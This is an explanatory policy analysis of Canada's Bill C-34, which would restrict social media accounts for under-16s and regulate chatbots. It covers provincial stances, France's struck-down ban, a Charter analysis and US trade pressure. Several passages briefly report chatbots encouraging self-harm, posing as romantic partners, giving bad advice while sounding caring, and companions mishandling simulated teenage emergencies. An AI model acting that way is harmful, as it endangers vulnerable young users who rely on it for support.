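| Ontario | Considering a social media ban for under-16s with Ottawa, and a near-total ban on phones at school |
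| Saskatchewan | Planned to survey parents; Premier Scott Moe thought national limits would be more effective |
| British Columbia | Preferred a federal law but was prepared to act without one |
| Alberta | Not considering restrictions in late April |
| New Brunswick | Asked Ottawa in June to ban social media for under-16s |
| Nova Scotia | Ministers said a ban was a federal responsibility; the province has banned phones in schools |

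British Columbia came closest to Manitoba's position. Attorney General Niki Sharma cited the Tumbler Ridge shooting as an example of harm from chatbots and suggested an "alliance" of provinces, CJME reported. An alliance would leave fewer provinces where a teenager could falsely claim to live to get around a ban. Sharma had already met Miller and Solomon in Ottawa in March and followed up with a letter setting out the legislation B.C. wanted, according to Energeticcity.ca (2026).

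In Nova Scotia, Liberal politician Iain Rankin was still pushing for a ban after Manitoba's announcement, and told Hot Country 103.5 that the province could be second. New Brunswick Premier Susan Holt preferred to ask Ottawa for a national ban. She released her letter to the prime minister on 9 June, the day before Miller tabled Bill C-34 (Ridder, 2026, *New Brunswick premier calls for national social media ban for children*).

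C-34 gave provinces less reason to pass their own laws. Brodbeck (2026), in *Halting social media harm requires national solution*, argued that a federal law made far more sense than separate provincial ones. That is persuasive for social media, where a company would otherwise need to know which province each teenager lives in. The argument is weaker for chatbots, because C-34 sets no national age limit for them that could replace Kinew's.

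On 22 July, the premiers issued a statement supporting federal legislation in principle, but it did not commit them to every part of C-34. Quebec's committee, for example, wanted a lower minimum age than the bill's and would have let parents consent.

Miller had said in April that Ottawa needed the provinces too, because it "can't regulate the educational system". *Any social media ban for kids must be national in scope* (Patel, 2026) reported that he called the protection of children online "a shared jurisdiction". The federal statement on his 27 November meeting with his provincial counterparts emphasized parents' role, which fits Quebec's proposal better than the account rule.

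### Education and mental health services

The Toronto doctor Charlotte Moore Hepburn advised the heritage committee to expand digital education and mental health services alongside regulation, but the provinces control both services. MediaPolicy.ca calls this a "sticky constitutional obstacle" and says that, regrettably, MPs will probably ignore her advice.

Parliament can't write Manitoba's curriculum or run its clinics, but the federal government can offer provinces money for agreed purposes, as it does for health care. It already funds the 9-8-8 suicide line. It would have to provide the money through a budget and agreements with the provinces, since an amendment to C-34 could not make a province hire a counsellor.

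Moore Hepburn's argument is especially strong when applied to Manitoba's plan. In the Ontario school surveys, students who turned to chatbots for emotional support were more likely than others to have serious emotional problems. A ban on all chatbots would take that support away from under-16s even if no one was ready to replace it. Some of them might be better off without it, but they would still need help.

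Manitoba controls the schools and most of the health services that could provide that help. CJME reported in April that the province's legislation was expected to focus on educating the public about the effects on children's mental health. That would provide some of the education but no treatment. Kinew should fund counselling that children can reach in the evening, when some of them talk to chatbots, before he bars them from using chatbots.

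Before any ban, schools could also begin teaching 13- to 15-year-olds how recommendation systems work, how sexual extortion usually starts and why a chatbot that sounds caring may still give bad advice. The province could run the "boating licence" course that some federal witnesses proposed.

Well-meant lessons do not always work, though. A trial in 84 British schools, published in 2022, found that teaching mindfulness to young teenagers did not improve their mental health more than the schools' usual lessons did. Manitoba could introduce its lessons in randomly chosen schools first and survey students in all schools. It would then know within a year or two whether the lessons helped, without needing any new power over technology companies.

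## Could courts or trade pressure stop the law?

On 14 August 2026, France's Conseil constitutionnel, a court that can review laws before they take effect, struck down a national social media ban for under-15s about two weeks before it was due to start. The ruling doesn't bind Canadian judges, but they would test the under-16 account rule in a similar way.

### What the French court decided

Two groups of opposition deputies challenged Article 1 of the law, which contained the ban. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026) held that protecting children from addiction, isolation, pornography, harassment and fraud can justify limiting their access to social media, but the judges objected to how far this ban went.

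The French ban applied to any platform where users can connect, share content and discover other people, whatever its features, dangers or existing protections. The exceptions were narrow, mainly for encyclopedias, educational resources and open-source software projects. *France's social media ban for under-15s is struck down* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists WhatsApp and some online games among the services the ban would have covered. So the ban could apply to services that nobody had shown to be risky for children.

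The ban also applied to everyone under 15, regardless of age, maturity or family situation, and parents could not lift it or allow particular services. The judges concluded that it disproportionately limited freedom of expression.

Their other ground was privacy. Keeping out under-15s meant adults would have to prove their age too, and the legislators had set no conditions or limits on how platforms could ask for that proof.

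The ruling removed only Article 1. The law's ban on phones in high schools survived because the deputies had not challenged it, so its survival does not mean the judges approved it.

President Emmanuel Macron responded by ordering a "legally robust" replacement, which he wanted in force by spring, according to ABC News' *France’s top court blocks under-15 social media ban, citing constitutional freedoms* (2026). In early September, Stanciuc's *Macron asks Brussels for an under-15s social media ban* (2026) reported that he had also asked the European Commission for an EU-wide ban. On 14 September, Macron announced that France had sent a revised text to Brussels.

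The new version of the French text would let 13- to 15-year-olds use social media with a parent's permission, according to Euractiv's *La France opte pour des restrictions moins strictes sur les réseaux sociaux*. Leduc (2026), in *Écrans des adolescents*, adds that it concentrates on removing addictive features instead of blocking whole platforms. Both changes answer the judges' objections. But Loupia (2026), in *Réseaux sociaux interdits aux mineurs*, reported on 30 October that the Commission had asked Austria to hold back its ban for at least a year while the EU adopts common rules. The same delay could apply to France, and Macron leaves office next year.

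### Would C-34 have passed the French test?

| The judges' concern | French ban | C-34's account rule |
|---|---|---|
| Services with no established risk | Covered nearly all social platforms | Covers services Cabinet names, but Cabinet need not find a risk first |
| Protections a service already has | Made no difference | Can earn the service an exemption |
| Parents' judgment | No role | No role |
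| The child's maturity | No role | No role |
| Privacy in age checks | No conditions in the law | Tests for the use, protection and deletion of data |

C-34 would probably have done better than the French law, especially on privacy. It also bars only accounts, while that law barred access altogether. But C-34 gives parents no more say than the French law did, and until the Commission can grant exemptions, a platform's safeguards would make no difference in Canada either.

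### Does the account rule limit free expression?

Section 2(b) of the Charter protects freedom of expression for "everyone". The Canadian Constitution Foundation's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, Explained* argues that this includes people under 16, and it is right, because the section has no minimum age. The Supreme Court of Canada has held that the right protects listeners as well as speakers.

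A court would probably have little difficulty finding that the law limits expression, since it would order companies to refuse an account to a 15-year-old who wants to post about the closing of her town's swimming pool. The government's best argument against that finding is that nobody has a right to an account with a private company. Instagram already turns away 12-year-olds and can close an adult's account for breaking its rules, but those are the company's own choices rather than orders from the government.

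The government would then have to justify the limit under section 1 of the Charter. Courts use a test from *R. v. Oakes*, a 1986 drug case, which has four steps:

1. The law has a pressing and substantial aim.
2. The limit is rationally connected to that aim.
3. It impairs the right as little as reasonably possible.
4. Its benefits outweigh its harmful effects.

A law that fails any step of the test is unconstitutional. No Canadian court has considered the account rule, so lawyers could reasonably disagree with much of this analysis of how the test applies to it.

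MediaPolicy.ca warns that a blanket ban could be challenged over freedom of expression. The government has published a *Charter Statement* on C-34, but it isn't a legal opinion on whether the bill is constitutional, and it doesn't bind a court. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-63* (2024) explains that the justice minister has to prepare a statement like this for every government bill to inform debate.

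### The aim and the connection

The government should pass the first step easily, since few judges would deny that protecting children is a pressing aim. When Miller tabled the bill, he cited data showing that 52% of young people had received unsolicited sexual images online (Trinh, 2026, *Could PM Carney's social media ban be derailed by Trump*). According to the Government of Canada summary, one in four people aged 12 to 17 have reported being cyberbullied. A challenger could reply that these figures show harm on the Internet generally and don't explain why the age limit is 16, but that objection is better suited to the later steps.

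To show a rational connection, the government needs only a reasonable basis to think the rule would help. A child without an account is harder for strangers to message and for platforms to profile. The best counterargument comes from Australia, where most children who lost their accounts kept watching without one, and so could have lost whatever protections came with a teenager's account. The rule would probably still pass this test, because it could help somewhat even if it didn't work well.

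### Could Parliament have done less?

Minimal impairment would probably decide the case. Two Supreme Court decisions on advertising show how it could go either way.

In *Irwin Toy* (1989), three of five judges found that Quebec's ban on advertising to children was a justified limit on expression. They held that legislators have some room to choose between reasonable options when a law protects a vulnerable group and the social science is disputed. The research on teenagers and social media is similarly disputed, so the government would rely heavily on this case.

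A challenger would rely on *RJR-MacDonald* (1995), in which the court struck down a near-total ban on tobacco advertising. The government had not shown that a partial ban would work less well, and it had refused to disclose documents about the alternatives it had considered. Parliament then passed a narrower law, which the court upheld in 2007.

C-34 itself contains several alternatives to the account rule. The bill relies on its design rules and safety plans to protect 16- and 17-year-olds, and a challenger would ask why Parliament didn't try them first for 15-year-olds. Another alternative is parental consent, which the revised French text now includes. The heritage committee also recommended banning targeted advertising to children instead of setting an age limit, and the government would have to explain why it did the reverse.

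The Canadian Civil Liberties Association offers another alternative. Tamir Israel, who works on privacy and technology there, wants the bill to set age-appropriate design requirements based on the age a child declares. This would spare adults from age checks, but children who want fewer restrictions would claim to be older, as many already do. The Supreme Court has said that an alternative counts only if it would achieve the law's aim in a "real and substantial" way, and a system that relies on children to give their true age might not.

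#### The exemption

The exemption, which the French law lacked, is the government's best answer to the charge that it chose a blanket ban. If it works, the rule applies only to platforms that have failed to make themselves safe.

A court would want to know whether a platform could get an exemption in practice. The House of Commons of Canada text doesn't guarantee criteria or a deadline. A commentator in Canadian Lawyer's *Details are vague about how Bill C-34 will ban kids* doesn't expect exemptions for major platforms such as Facebook or X. If that is right, exemptions would do little for most teenagers. Teenagers also couldn't apply for one themselves, so a 15-year-old's freedom to post would depend on whether a company decided to apply.

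Treating all children alike could be a legal problem because of *A.C. v. Manitoba*, a 2009 case about a 14-year-old Jehovah's Witness who refused a blood transfusion. The Supreme Court upheld a law that let judges order treatment for under-16s, but only because judges had to give more weight to a young person's views the more mature she was. The case did not involve section 2(b), and platforms would not be expected to assess each user's maturity individually. Still, a challenger could cite it as Canadian support for the objection the French judges raised. Parliament could partly address that objection by letting parents consent for 14- and 15-year-olds.

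#### Accounts only

Limiting the rule to accounts also helps the government, because children could still read and watch without an account. But a 15-year-old would lose much more of her freedom to speak than of her freedom to receive information, because she couldn't post, comment or organize a protest on the service. The government could respond that she can still use most messaging apps, speak at school or start a website, although none of these gives her the same audience.

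#### The timing

The order in which Cabinet brings the law's provisions into force could matter more than any other detail. If the ban starts 18 months before the first exemption, a judge hearing a challenge in that period would be reviewing what is nearly a blanket ban. The government would have to argue that teenagers on a safe platform should lose their accounts because the regulator isn't ready, an administrative problem the government itself created.

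According to MediaPolicy.ca, the rule's legality will depend on "how sleekly it is implemented". The delay that Emily Laidlaw proposed would therefore make the rule easier to defend in court, as well as fairer to teenagers. With that delay and clear criteria, the government would have a reasonable chance of winning on minimal impairment, but if the ban came first, it would more likely lose.

### Weighing the benefits against the costs

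At the last step, a judge would weigh how much the rule helps. The average harm from social media is probably small, though some children suffer much more. The rule would also cause some isolated teenagers to lose support they can't easily find elsewhere.

The judge would also have to weigh the law's effect on adults. The Justice Centre (2026) argues that the rule would force every Canadian to show ID or go through an age check, violating the privacy of millions of adults and displacing parents' authority. Most adults would probably pass without showing ID, but platforms would still have to check their ages.

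Canada has very roughly 2.7 million children aged 10 to 15. Suppose 25 million adults use the platforms Cabinet names. If the share of children with accounts fell by about 10 percentage points, as it did in Australia's first months, about 270,000 children would lose theirs, and platforms would have checked about 90 adults for each of them. If half the children had accounts and all those accounts were closed, the figure would be about 19. The number of adults is a guess, but the comparison shows that a badly enforced rule would be harder to justify than one that worked.

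### How long a case could take

The French judges ruled within a month of the deputies' challenge. Canadian courts usually hear a challenge only after a law has passed, and a case can take years to reach the Supreme Court. A 14-year-old who sued on the day she lost her account could easily turn 16 before the trial ended, as one of the teenagers who challenged Australia's law did. Companies can also challenge laws, as Irwin Toy did.

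Judges can suspend a law while they consider a challenge, but they rarely do. Even if the government lost, the court could leave the rule in place for a year or so while Parliament rewrote it. Parliament could also use section 33 of the Charter, the notwithstanding clause, to keep the rule despite section 2(b) for five years at a time. Federal governments have avoided using that power, and it would be hard to defend using it to take away teenagers' accounts.

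Cabinet could get an answer sooner by asking the Supreme Court for its opinion before bringing the rule into force. It could do this while setting up the Commission, which will take time anyway.

### What would survive a ruling

A Canadian court could strike down the account rule and leave the rest of C-34 in place. It could also reject only the regulation that names a particular service, if the evidence of risk on that service was weak.

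Other parts of the bill could also be challenged. The CCLA calls the duties on operators "alarmingly broad" and expects companies to go further than the law requires, limiting users' expression and privacy. That concern is strongest for the chatbot duties, which lack the protection for expression that the social media sections include.

The hateful content category is also in dispute. The Conservatives want to limit it to the "intense and extreme" hatred that criminal law requires, while the government can answer that C-34 carries no jail terms and does not require platforms to remove hateful posts. Taylor Owen told the committee that users have no Charter right to receive amplified content. That is a good defence of limits on recommendations, but it doesn't help someone whose lawful post a platform deletes to avoid a fine.

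### Would a ban on all chatbots survive?

A court would apply the same four steps to the chatbot ban that Liberal members voted for. The ban would be easier to defend than the account rule in one respect, because a 15-year-old who can't use ChatGPT would lose a source of information and a writing tool but could still publish her opinions and talk to other people.

The government's defence of a chatbot ban would be weaker in most other respects. Protecting children from chatbots that encourage self-harm is clearly a pressing aim, and a ban is rationally connected to it. But the resolution would have barred use as well as accounts, with no exemption for safe products and almost none for useful ones. A student would lose a chatbot that helps her with algebra because a different one might pose as a romantic partner. The argument that teenagers need to leave social media together would also help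 the government much less with chatbots.

A challenger could also cite the government's own statements. Miller has said chatbots have an important role in education, and officials said the evidence of harm was less robust than for social media. A broad ban would probably fail the minimal impairment test. C-34's chatbot duties would be an obvious alternative, as would New York's approach of banning particular features for minors. Laidlaw has suggested that children's legitimate uses for AI would make a broad ban vulnerable.

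A minimum age for companion chatbots alone would have a much better chance, particularly if a company could get an exemption by showing that its product was safe. The government could cite tests in which companions responded appropriately to simulated teenage health emergencies far less often than general assistants did. It would still need a definition that didn't cover every friendly assistant.

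### American pressure

US trade threats could put pressure on Cabinet much sooner than a court case would. Canada recently gave way to such pressure over its digital services tax, a 3% levy on revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users. President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over the tax in June 2025, and Ottawa dropped it two days later, just before the first payments were due.

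The government was making a similar retreat when Miller tabled C-34. Canada's broadcasting regulator had ordered American streaming services to put 15% of their Canadian revenue towards Canadian content. *'Kids just aren't on the bargaining table'* (Van Dyk, 2026) reported that the government was expected to have the regulator reverse that decision, which the Trump administration had also criticized.

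In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he thought discriminated against American companies. According to Van Dyk, his administration has also signalled that it is willing to fight social media bans abroad, in a response to a British consultation. Michael Geist told Trinh that parts of C-34 "may face some real trade pressure".

Asked about this in June, Miller replied, "Kids just aren't on the bargaining table. Hard stop." He said protecting children was different from deciding how an industry shares its money, and he thought the Americans wanted to protect children too. He added that the platforms were taking a different approach to this bill.

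Meta's first response partly supports him. CFJC Today reported that the company called social media bans "counterproductive" but said it was encouraged that the government seemed to recognize the value of services with good safeguards for teenagers, and gave its own Teen Accounts as an example. Google said only that it was assessing the legislation and had invested heavily in safety. A company that hopes for an exemption has less reason to ask Washington for help, at least until the Commission turns it down.

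### Which trade rules could Washington use?

The Trump administration does not appear to have cited a particular trade provision against C-34. The provisions it would most likely cite are in the Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement (CUSMA) and American trade law.

| Provision | Possible American complaint | Canada's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| CUSMA articles 15.3 and 19.4, equal treatment | Nearly all the companies affected are American | The rules don't depend on nationality |
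| CUSMA article 19.17, liability for users' content | Canada penalizes platforms for what users post | The penalties are for inadequate safeguards, not for individual posts |
| CUSMA article 19.16, source code and algorithms | The Commission could demand trade secrets | Regulators may require them for a specific investigation |
| Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 | The law is unreasonable and burdens American business | None that binds Washington; Canada could only negotiate or retaliate |

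Canada would have a good defence under CUSMA. The agreement includes exceptions for measures needed to protect public morals, health and privacy, and specifically allows measures against the sexual exploitation of children online. C-34's age checks for pornography would also apply to Pornhub, which is run from Montreal, so the bill wouldn't burden only foreign companies.

The equal-treatment complaint is still worth taking seriously because a threshold based on user numbers would cover mostly American services, as the revenue thresholds in the digital services tax did. The complaint would be much stronger if Cabinet named Instagram but spared a Canadian competitor with similar risks.

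Section 301 is the greater danger, because the United States can use it to impose tariffs without first winning a case under CUSMA. The agreement's July 2026 review gave the United States another chance to raise digital rules. Any member can also withdraw from CUSMA on six months' notice, and that threat matters far more to Canada than one bill does.

Even so, attacking a law that protects children would be awkward for the United States. New York and California have passed restrictions on what chatbots can do with minors, and a US Senate committee unanimously backed barring under-18s from AI companions. American negotiators would find it easier to object to the law's penalties and charges. C-34's penalties can reach 3% of a company's global revenue, and section 125 would let Cabinet charge companies for the Commission's costs. American officials could see that charge as a small digital services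 tax.

As of early December, there was no public sign that Washington had taken trade action over C-34 or that Ottawa had weakened the bill to avoid it. The Liberals have a majority, so trade pressure is unlikely to defeat the bill in Parliament. It could have more effect after the bill passes, because Cabinet would decide when the account rule starts and which services it covers. Ministers could leave out one large platform without a vote or an explanation, which could give Washington much of what it wanted. MPs could make that harder by requiring Cabinet to publish its reasons whenever it leaves out a platform that many children use.
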